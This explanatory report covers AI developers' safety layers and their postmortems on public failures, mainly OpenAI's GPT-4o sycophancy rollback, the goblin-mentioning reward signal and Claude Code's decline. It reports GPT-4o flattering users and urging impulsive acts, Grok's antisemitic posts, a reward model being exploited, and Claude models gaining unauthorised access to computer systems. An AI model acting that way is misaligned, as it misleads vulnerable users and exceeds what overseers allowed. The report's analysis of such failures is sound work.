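# What AI developers revealed about their safety systems after public failures

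## The layers of a safety stack and the kinds of evidence about them

Companies that run AI chatbots publish technical documents when they launch a new model. Some also publish a postmortem when a product fails in public, explaining what failed, why, and what the company will change. Software firms have long written postmortems about outages. Since 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have written them about their products' behaviour, after an image generator drew historically inaccurate pictures of people, a chatbot flattered its users and another posted antisemitic remarks. These postmortems have to describe the part of the system that failed, which the launch documents may never have mentioned.

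A chatbot's answer comes from a trained model and the systems around it. A "safety stack" is the set of layers a developer uses to make the deployed system behave safely: training, instructions, surrounding code, filters, review before launch and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI used the term in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) for the protections around one of its flagship models.

### What happens to a message

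In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI gave the example of a user who says that after two nights without sleep they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might take this as play and so reinforce it. The model, a large neural network, writes the reply, and its training has already fixed how it tends to respond. The runtime layer is everything else that acts while the chatbot is in use, and a developer can change it without retraining the model.

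In some products, the first step is to select which model will answer. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, has a router that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI has also re-routed sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, so the sleepless driver's message might go to a model other than the one the user picked.

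The developer places a system prompt before the user's words. This text instructs the model, and the user normally never sees it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps supplies current information, for instance about the company's products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority over messages from outside developers who build on the model, and to give those messages priority over the user's. A system prompt is easy to edit, but OpenAI judges that it affects answers less than a change in training does.

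Other code then assembles the rest of what the model will read. This includes the conversation so far and may include notes on earlier chats, as well as retrieved material such as web pages, a user's email or posts on a social network. If the driver had spoken of suicide a week before, ChatGPT might now receive a "safety summary", a short factual note that a separate model writes and OpenAI keeps for a limited time. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that the summaries and the training that went with them improved safe responses across multiple conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The company ran those tests itself, on conversations it had built to be difficult.

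Code of this sort can make answers worse even when the model itself hasn't changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces some of the forgetfulness that users noticed in its programming tool to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on an update "upstream" of the chatbot that brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts on X. Retrieved text creates a separate risk called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a page that the model is likely to read. OpenAI trains its models to ignore such instructions. It also limits browsing to cached pages once the system has called a connector to a source such as a user's email, so that no live web request can send the data out.

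An image system may use prompt rewriting, which automatically alters or extends the user's request before the model receives it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from image requests, filled in missing detail and specified a more diverse group of people when the request left them undescribed. OpenAI warned that rewriting can alter a request's meaning and admitted that early versions had sometimes added people to scenes. Google offers business customers a similar tool. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists it as on by default for several Imagen models, and customers get the rewritten text back only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Google was less exact about its consumer product. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had "tuned" the feature to show a range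 of people, but "tuned" could mean training, a system prompt or rewriting.

Classifiers are separate models that label requests or answers, for example as dangerous, so that the system can block, flag or reroute them. DALL·E 3 had classifiers before and after the image model, along with lists of blocked words. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can watch one conversation at once. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that when one fires, the system can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. A company can also add a filter in a hurry. After Grok's July 2025 posts, xAI announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

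Monitoring continues after the model replies. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal misuse that no single message would show. When a user appears to be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI sends the conversation to human reviewers, who may ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, refer the case to the police.

Developers use several layers because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic planned four of them (access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and rapid response to successful attacks), each meant to catch what the previous ones had missed. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a very long conversation, and that classifiers have underestimated the severity of the content they were checking. If the sleepless driver received an encouraging reply, the fault could therefore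 lie in the training, the routing, the instructions, the missing context or the filter, and the reply alone would not be enough to determine which.

### What happens before launch

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. OpenAI's postmortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the plainest account of this stage from a large developer. In that account, post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

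The scores come from several reward signals at once. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The relative weights matter as much as the list. A weighted sum is the simplest way to picture this:

total score = w₁ × (signal 1) + w₂ × (signal 2) + …

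Suppose a model's reward combines two signals, accuracy and user approval. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.74. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70, although nobody has changed either signal or decided that flattery is good. A model can become sycophantic in this way, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Reward signals can also be quite narrow. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) concerns one that the company had built for an optional "Nerdy" personality.

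Next the developer tests the candidate model. An offline evaluation runs it on a fixed set of messages before any user has access to it, often with another model grading the responses. Experienced staff also talk to it at length, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and internal or external red teams attack it to find weaknesses. In an A/B test, a small share of users receive the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares thumbs-up ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Some tests are launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release, while the results of others are only recorded. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. Its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception were used more to track progress.

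### What a system card is for

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's testing, risks and safeguards. OpenAI described its GPT-5.6 card as a report of its work on the model's risks "before deployment". Anthropic releases a card with each new model family, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it released one "for big new launches".

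That timing explains much of what the cards leave out. A card describes one model as the developer tested it up to a certain day, but the product with the same name keeps changing. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, and prompts and filters can change far more often. Published test scores can also become outdated. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI cautioned that its figures for older models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those it had published at launch.

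OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. An addendum to the GPT-5 card compared the August and October 2025 versions of the model, and OpenAI issued another card for GPT-5.6 distinguishing the July and August 2026 releases. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed dated monthly updates beside the cards for new models. Some older cards also described more than the model. The DALL·E 3 card of 2023, for example, had a section headed "Mitigation Stack" that covered refusals, blocklists, rewriting and classifiers. Whether a postmortem revealed anything new therefore has to be judged case by case.

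### The cases

| Date | What happened | Layer that the disclosure exposed | Main account |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini drew inaccurate images of people and refused harmless requests | "Tuning" on top of the Imagen 2 image model, layer unspecified | Raghavan, for Google |
| February 2025 | Grok censored posts that accused Elon Musk of spreading misinformation | System prompt | xAI |
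| April 2025 | GPT-4o became markedly sycophantic | Reward signals; review before launch | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Grok brought "white genocide" into unrelated conversations | System prompt; control over who may edit it | xAI |
| July 2025 | Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X | Code that supplied outdated instructions | xAI, through Engadget |
| April 2026 | OpenAI explained why its models kept mentioning goblins | A personality reward signal; reuse of model outputs as training data | OpenAI |
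| April 2026 | Anthropic explained a decline in Claude Code | Default effort setting; context-handling code; system prompt | Anthropic |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems | None named at first; Anthropic was still analysing the incidents | Anthropic |

The behaviour was clearly traced to training in only two of the eight cases, GPT-4o and the goblins. In four others (the three Grok incidents and Claude Code), the developer attributed the fault to instructions, settings or code outside the model. A company can change any of these without releasing a new model, so the change wouldn't prompt a new system card.

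### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on these cases.

- A developer's narrative can name causes and decisions that nobody outside the company could have observed, but readers usually have to take the causal claim on trust.
- A developer's measurements tie cause to effect more tightly, for example through ablation (removing one component at a time to see what it contributes), although the company picks the data and outsiders can seldom rerun the analysis.
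- Published prompts give the exact wording of one layer and nothing about the training or the filters.
- Inference from outputs can establish that behaviour changed, and roughly when, but several layers could have produced the same change.
- Reporters, courts and outside investigators can bring out what a company omitted, within the limits of their leaks, legal powers or permitted access.
- Controlled experiments can demonstrate that a suspected cause is enough to produce the behaviour in a model the researchers control, which falls short of proving that it did so in the commercial product.
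- Comparing documents from before and after a failure can date a disclosure, though a component missing from the earlier document may still have existed.

Published prompts seem the firmest of these kinds of evidence because they are the actual instructions, but they can be incomplete and may not explain why a rule exists. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and states that other chats use unpublished versions. On 28 April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a line from the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that forbade talk of goblins, raccoons and pigeons unless the user's query called for it. The line showed that OpenAI had a problem with unwanted mentions of goblins, but not what had caused it. OpenAI publicly explained a day later that the cause was a training reward.

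An outsider can learn a surprising amount from a system's outputs. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that it had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ (2026) judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's later postmortem, though the postmortem did not verify every claim she made.

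### The developer's own account

Only the developer has the reward weights and the A/B results and knows who decided to launch. Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o episode "relatively thin" but welcomed the second for describing in detail how the company creates and tests updates. He likened it to a good outage postmortem. Outsiders could not have learned those details by prompting ChatGPT. But inside knowledge has limits. Anthropic conceded that its staff's own use of Claude Code and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults, and it credited users' reports with making the diagnosis possible.

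The same company has customers and a reputation to protect, and it decides where to draw the boundary of the fault. Raghavan took care to separate the Gemini app from Search and from Google's "underlying AI models". Anthropic placed all three of its faults in the products built around Claude and wrote that its API, the service through which other firms use the model, was unaffected. Both statements may well be accurate, but they are also the ones each company would have preferred to make. In xAI's case, two accounts from interested parties pointed to different layers. The company blamed an update to upstream code, while Musk, its founder, complained on 12 July 2025 of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reported. Both could be true, since bad instructions may do more damage to a badly trained model, but neither account alone would have suggested that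 interaction.

Developers sometimes have a good reason to leave out details. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI chose not to describe every defence against prompt injection, because attackers adapt to the defences they know about.

Some statements in the same postmortem therefore deserve more trust than others. Anthropic gave dates and version numbers for its changes, which users could compare with their own records. OpenAI admitted that it had launched the GPT-4o update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and a company has little reason to invent such an admission. Its explanation of why the update made the model sycophantic deserves less trust, because OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and wrote only that the combined changes "may have played a part".

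## A developer's own narrative: OpenAI on the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI began rolling out an update to it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company had withdrawn the update by the following Tuesday and published two explanations of what went wrong by the end of that week. The longer one, dated 2 May, described OpenAI's training and review in far more detail than its release notes had.

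### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI presented the update as a modest improvement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted on 25 April that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin (2025) reported. OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores, saying that such improvements are hard to quantify. In a one-paragraph entry in its *Model Release Notes* that day, the company told users that GPT-4o would choose better when to save memories, be stronger at science and mathematics, and guide conversations more actively. It did not mention any change to how it trained the model.

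Users began to complain over the weekend. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, described a screenshot in which the model warmly encouraged someone who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that day, in a post on X that BGR quoted, Altman admitted that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. The same night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first. According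 to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), everyone had the old version by late Tuesday.

Altman referred to the "last couple of" updates, but both of OpenAI's explanations deal with only one. The Decoder's report on the rollout had already quoted him conceding that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it overpraises. OpenAI also acknowledged on 2 May that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The 27 March version, which preceded the April update, may therefore have had a milder form of the same fault. If so, the changes that OpenAI blamed worsened an existing tendency rather than creating it.

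The overnight change to the system prompt also produced a false lead. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison (2025) then compared the old and new prompts, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old text instructed the model to "match the user's vibe". The new text told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap while the rollback went ahead. Within the week OpenAI blamed the model's training, although McLaughlin's remark and the leaked text had both suggested that the system prompt was the cause.

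### The explanations of 29 April and 2 May

OpenAI's shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and gave one cause: the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Will Depue, a member of its technical staff, made the same point on X, as VentureBeat reported. In a Reddit question-and-answer session that week, Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, conceded that OpenAI had not built enough nuance into its use of signals such as thumbs-up clicks, according to *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025). None of these statements explained what tests the update had passed or why anyone had approved it.

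On 2 May OpenAI supplied much of the missing detail. It described how it trains updates and which reviews they must pass. It disclosed that it had trained this update with a new reward signal, and admitted that it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and that some expert testers had been uneasy.

OpenAI's diagnosis had also changed. On 29 April it blamed the short-term feedback it had used. On 2 May it blamed a set of changes that had each looked beneficial but combined badly. These accounts are compatible, since users click a thumbs-up moments after reading an answer, which makes it short-term feedback. But the first account suggests that OpenAI needed a better measure of whether people are still satisfied later, while the second suggests that it needed to test the finished model for faults that no single change had shown.

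The company also described the thumbs data in two ways that are hard to reconcile. On 29 April it described using the clicks as a routine part of teaching its models to apply the Model Spec. Three days later it wrote that the April update had "introduced an additional reward signal" from the clicks. Willison (2025), commenting on the longer post, was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Perhaps OpenAI had previously used them to select training examples or compare versions, and only in April began using them to score answers during reinforcement learning, but it did not clarify this.

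Nathan Lambert, who writes about model training, judged the review procedures in OpenAI's 2 May account to be standard practice. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), he wrote that he would have described them in much the same way without OpenAI's help. He found the hints about training more interesting. He also expected people to cite the post as one of the best summaries of how a leading developer decides whether to release an updated model.

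### What OpenAI disclosed about training

OpenAI's release notes list six dated updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and 25 April 2025, but on 2 May the company counted five major updates. Either one of the six did not count as major or the company left the faulty one out of its total. The notes seldom described changes in behaviour precisely. In August 2024 OpenAI told users that it would have liked to explain exactly how the new version's answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. It did report that users tended to prefer the new version.

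According to the 2 May post, OpenAI's staff prepare these updates by testing many small changes to the training separately, then combining the promising ones into a single model and evaluating it for launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others".

OpenAI wrote that its existing "primary reward signal" had been holding sycophancy in check, and that it believed the April changes had together weakened that signal's influence. It did not identify the signal or give its weight. Adding a new signal could have this effect, because in a weighted sum it reduces every other signal's share, even if their weights stay the same.

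The following numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Let *w* be the share of the weight that feedback carries, with the primary signal carrying the rest. The totals are then:

candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

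The totals are equal when *w* is 0.375, so the flattering answer wins once feedback carries more than 37.5% of the weight. The candid answer leads by 0.66 to 0.64 when feedback is at 35%, and the flattering answer leads by the same margin at 40%. This change of five percentage points switches which answer the training reinforces. Because reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over many answers, even a small lead can add up to a noticeable change in behaviour.

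The tipping point also depends on the gap between the two answers' scores on each signal. Here the candid answer scores 0.3 higher on the primary signal and the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher on feedback, so they tie when feedback carries 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%, of the weight. If the flattering answer had scored only 0.1 higher on feedback, they would have tied at 75%. To work out what happened in April, outsiders would therefore have needed to know both the weights and how the signals scored typical answers.

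Extending the example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. If one team tests user feedback at 25% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.70 and the flattering answer 0.60. Another team tests a different new signal at 20%, and this signal gives both answers the same scores as users do. The candid answer again scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. When OpenAI merges the two changes, the new signals together carry 45% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI did not say that the memory and data changes worked through extra reward signals, and they may have acted in some other way.

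Lambert also guessed at how OpenAI had used the thumbs data. During reinforcement learning the model writes new answers that no user has rated, so he inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts the rating, which then serves as the score. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. This one would have had to learn from single answers rated with a click, which is unusual but feasible. Lambert suspected that the reward model was too easy to exploit, so GPT-4o learned to earn high predicted ratings without becoming more useful. He also claimed that reinforcement learning will "always" pursue the simplest of several rewards. That is too strong, since the weight given to each reward also matters, but users' predictable liking for praise would certainly offer an easy way to raise the total.

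Thumbs data could plausibly lean towards praise because of who provides it. Lambert pointed out that people click thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but it is less obvious who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. In ChatGPT, the person clicking is nearly always the person who asked. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had "likely" amplified the shift.

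OpenAI hedged most of its causal explanation, writing "we believe" about the weakened primary signal and calling the whole diagnosis an "early assessment." It also named two other possible causes. One was ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which OpenAI had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert explained that this is hard to test because the effect differs from person to person. Memory can include stored facts about a user, their custom instructions and a search through earlier chats, so a thorough test would need many made-up users. The other possible cause was fresher training data, but OpenAI did not explain how newer data might make a model more flattering.

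An ablation that retrained the model first without the thumbs signal and then without the memory change could have separated their effects. OpenAI described no such experiment on 2 May, only four days after the rollback began. The thumbs signal is the most plausible cause in its account, but OpenAI offered it as an example of a contributing change and never claimed that it was enough to cause the sycophancy by itself.

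### What each review stage tested

The finished model then went through OpenAI's review. The table sets out the stages as the company described them.

| Stage | What it tested | Could it stop a launch? | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Not stated | "Generally looked good" |
| Spot checks by experts | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Not in this case | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
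| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Yes, though tests of hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress | No failure reported |
| Frontier-risk checks | Help with severe harm such as cyberattacks or bioweapons, for potentially frontier models | Not stated | OpenAI did not say whether it ran them |
| Red teaming | Resistance to known harms and discovery of new ones, for frontier models and risky new products | Not stated | OpenAI did not say whether it ran any |
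| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Not stated | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy at any stage. It was researching related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the deployment process. Its launch-blocking tests were mostly based on the assumption that the user was the source of danger, but in a sycophantic conversation the user is the person at risk and may be enjoying the exchange.

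The gap is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, as Nolan quoted it, already told the assistant to act as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise" when a user wants criticism. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The 2 May post partly explains how that could happen. OpenAI had extensive tests for some parts of the Model Spec, such as which instructions take priority, but none dedicated to the rule against sycophancy.

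The A/B test, which might have been expected to catch a fault in ordinary conversation, relied partly on thumbs ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model on such ratings, so a model that had learned to earn approval was likely to score well, and the test could not serve as an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI conceded only that its A/B tests lacked "the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail.

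The journalist Kelsey Piper had guessed at a second weakness before OpenAI published either explanation. In a comment that Nolan quoted, she compared the episode to New Coke, the reformulated drink that people liked in taste tests and then rejected. She argued that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that users come to hate flattery once it is everywhere. OpenAI later admitted that the users in its test seemed to like the model, which fits her guess. This does not confirm it, because OpenAI did not report how long the test lasted or whether approval fell as people kept using the new version.

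OpenAI's account of what its expert testers reported is more qualified than some of the coverage suggested. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of these subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

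Franzen thought the decision was a big mistake and asked why a company would employ expert testers if it did not give their views more weight than the crowd's. Lambert was more sympathetic. He estimated that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release, nearly all of them apparently good. He also noted that many models feel slightly strange to their testers, and that researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. Still, testers who can't quite name a problem may have found one that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI itself described the vibe checks as a way to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so the testers' disagreement with those measurements was a reason to find out what they had noticed. OpenAI mentioned no deadline or other reason why the launch could not wait for that.

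### What OpenAI promised to change

On 29 April OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* quoted Jang's explanation on Reddit that OpenAI was also working on presets because a single default to suit everybody was "not feasible".

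The promises of 2 May concerned review and communication. OpenAI undertook to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process;
- invite volunteers to try some updates in an opt-in "alpha" phase;
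- give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations.

The commitment to block launches over behaviour was the most important, because it dealt directly with the decision OpenAI regretted. But OpenAI set no threshold for how uneasy testers would have to be to stop a launch and gave them no veto, so the same managers could weigh similar evidence next time and launch again.

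OpenAI's promises also only partly matched its diagnosis. If a new reward signal had helped make the model flatter users, an obvious step was to say what would happen to that signal. On 2 May, OpenAI did not say whether it would remove the thumbs data, reduce its weight, or keep it and rely on better tests. Its 29 April pledge to emphasise long-term satisfaction came closest, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure satisfaction over months or turn it into a score for a single answer.

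Outsiders can check few of these commitments. They can see whether OpenAI publishes a release note and whether it lists limitations, but not how much weight a tester's doubts carry in a meeting. By June 2025, OpenAI was using the notes to report that it had rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, and why.

### What OpenAI left out

The largest omissions are numbers. OpenAI did not disclose the reward weights before or after the change, the scores from the offline evaluations, the number of people in the A/B test, or the margin by which they preferred the new model. Launching the update despite a few testers' unease would be much harder to defend if users had preferred it by only a percentage point or two than if they had preferred it overwhelmingly. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health but did not estimate how many users had received harmful encouragement during the few days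 the update was live.

OpenAI's post also names no individuals, not even an author, and attributes the decision to "we." It leaves out how many testers objected, whether anyone senior heard their doubts directly, and who had the authority to stop the release.

OpenAI also didn't address its motives, which many observers were discussing. Nolan thought the company had probably been trying to optimise ChatGPT for engagement. Lambert wrote that a surprising number of respected people in the field believed the change was intentional. He disagreed and called it a simple error of training and evaluation, partly because the people he knew who shaped model behaviour at AI companies weren't thinking about user retention at all. OpenAI's list of A/B metrics includes "usage patterns", which could mean anything from conversation length to how often people return. Without knowing what OpenAI counted, outsiders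 can't tell how far engagement influenced the launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the press has since reported that an internal team warned about sycophancy in a planned update and that management overrode the warning in favour of engagement metrics. If that update was the April one, the warning was much more specific than the vague unease OpenAI had described.

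## Developers' measurements of a cause: goblins, Claude Code and training environments

OpenAI published no figures to support its diagnosis when it explained the GPT-4o rollback. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released several investigations with figures, covering a harmless verbal habit, a programming tool whose performance had declined, faulty training tasks and a safety filter that had not been running.

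### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. It published no counts, so the rise for "goblin" could have been from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers or per thousand. OpenAI wrote that the level did not look especially alarming at the time.

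Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of answers gives a relative rate:

Nerdy answers: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7

all other answers: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342

ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

Answers from the Nerdy personality contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins, on average, as other answers. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the difference alone did not establish the cause. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to accept the strangeness of the world, which might well have led it to mention goblins without any special training. People who chose that personality may also have asked more often about fantasy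 games.

OpenAI suspected that training was the cause because its models had seemed to mention goblins more often from one release to the next. With help from Codex, its staff compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. Since both sets of answers came from the same tasks, differences between tasks can't explain the difference in score.

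The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how strong the preference was in each. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the reward had no tendency either way and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creatures about 1.3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation even with the smallest possible number of datasets.

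It is less clear that the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. The reward was meant to favour playful answers, which probably mention goblins more often than sober ones do. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again, but it did not report doing so. The distinction makes little difference to the resulting model, because reinforcement learning makes the whole high-scoring answer more likely, including any mention of goblins.

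OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. To find out why, the company tracked answers with and without the prompt through training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each group. In an invented example, mentions might triple from 100 to 300 per 10,000 answers with the prompt and from 2 to 6 without it. One would expect this pattern if the model learned a habit under one prompt and carried it over to others, and OpenAI said the evidence "suggests" that it did.

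OpenAI also proposed a loop that could have kept the habit growing. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often during training. The company then reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. Its staff found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not report how many examples there were or train a model without them, so it is impossible to tell how much of the spread came from recycled answers.

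In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt can't have been the whole cause. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the reward. OpenAI then removed the reward and training examples that contained creature words, but it reported no results from a model trained after both changes. Fewer mentions in a later model would support the general diagnosis, but they would not separate the effect of the reward from that of the recycled answers.

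The public learned of the problem a day before OpenAI published its account, from the line about creatures in Codex's instructions that Willison quoted. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the line came from a document OpenAI itself had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and inferred that it corrected a "past addiction" of the model's. OpenAI's account showed that the problem was current. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex had noticed it immediately, and the company had added the line as a stopgap. The line mentioned raccoons and pigeons because OpenAI had found them in the training data.

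OpenAI could measure this fault so closely partly because a text search can count the word "goblin" across millions of answers. Flattery can't be counted this way, so an equally careful study of GPT-4o's sycophancy would have needed people or models to judge each answer. Although "goblin" was easy to count, OpenAI's routine evaluations did not detect the problem, and the company looked for the word only after someone had noticed it.

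### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026 addressed complaints that Claude Code had been getting worse. Anthropic blamed three changes it had made to the product.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Purpose | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to a session | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
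| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The lower effort setting and the bug overlapped for twelve days, and between 10 and 16 April none of the three changes was in effect. Two users who complained in the same week might have been describing different faults. At first, Anthropic found user reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

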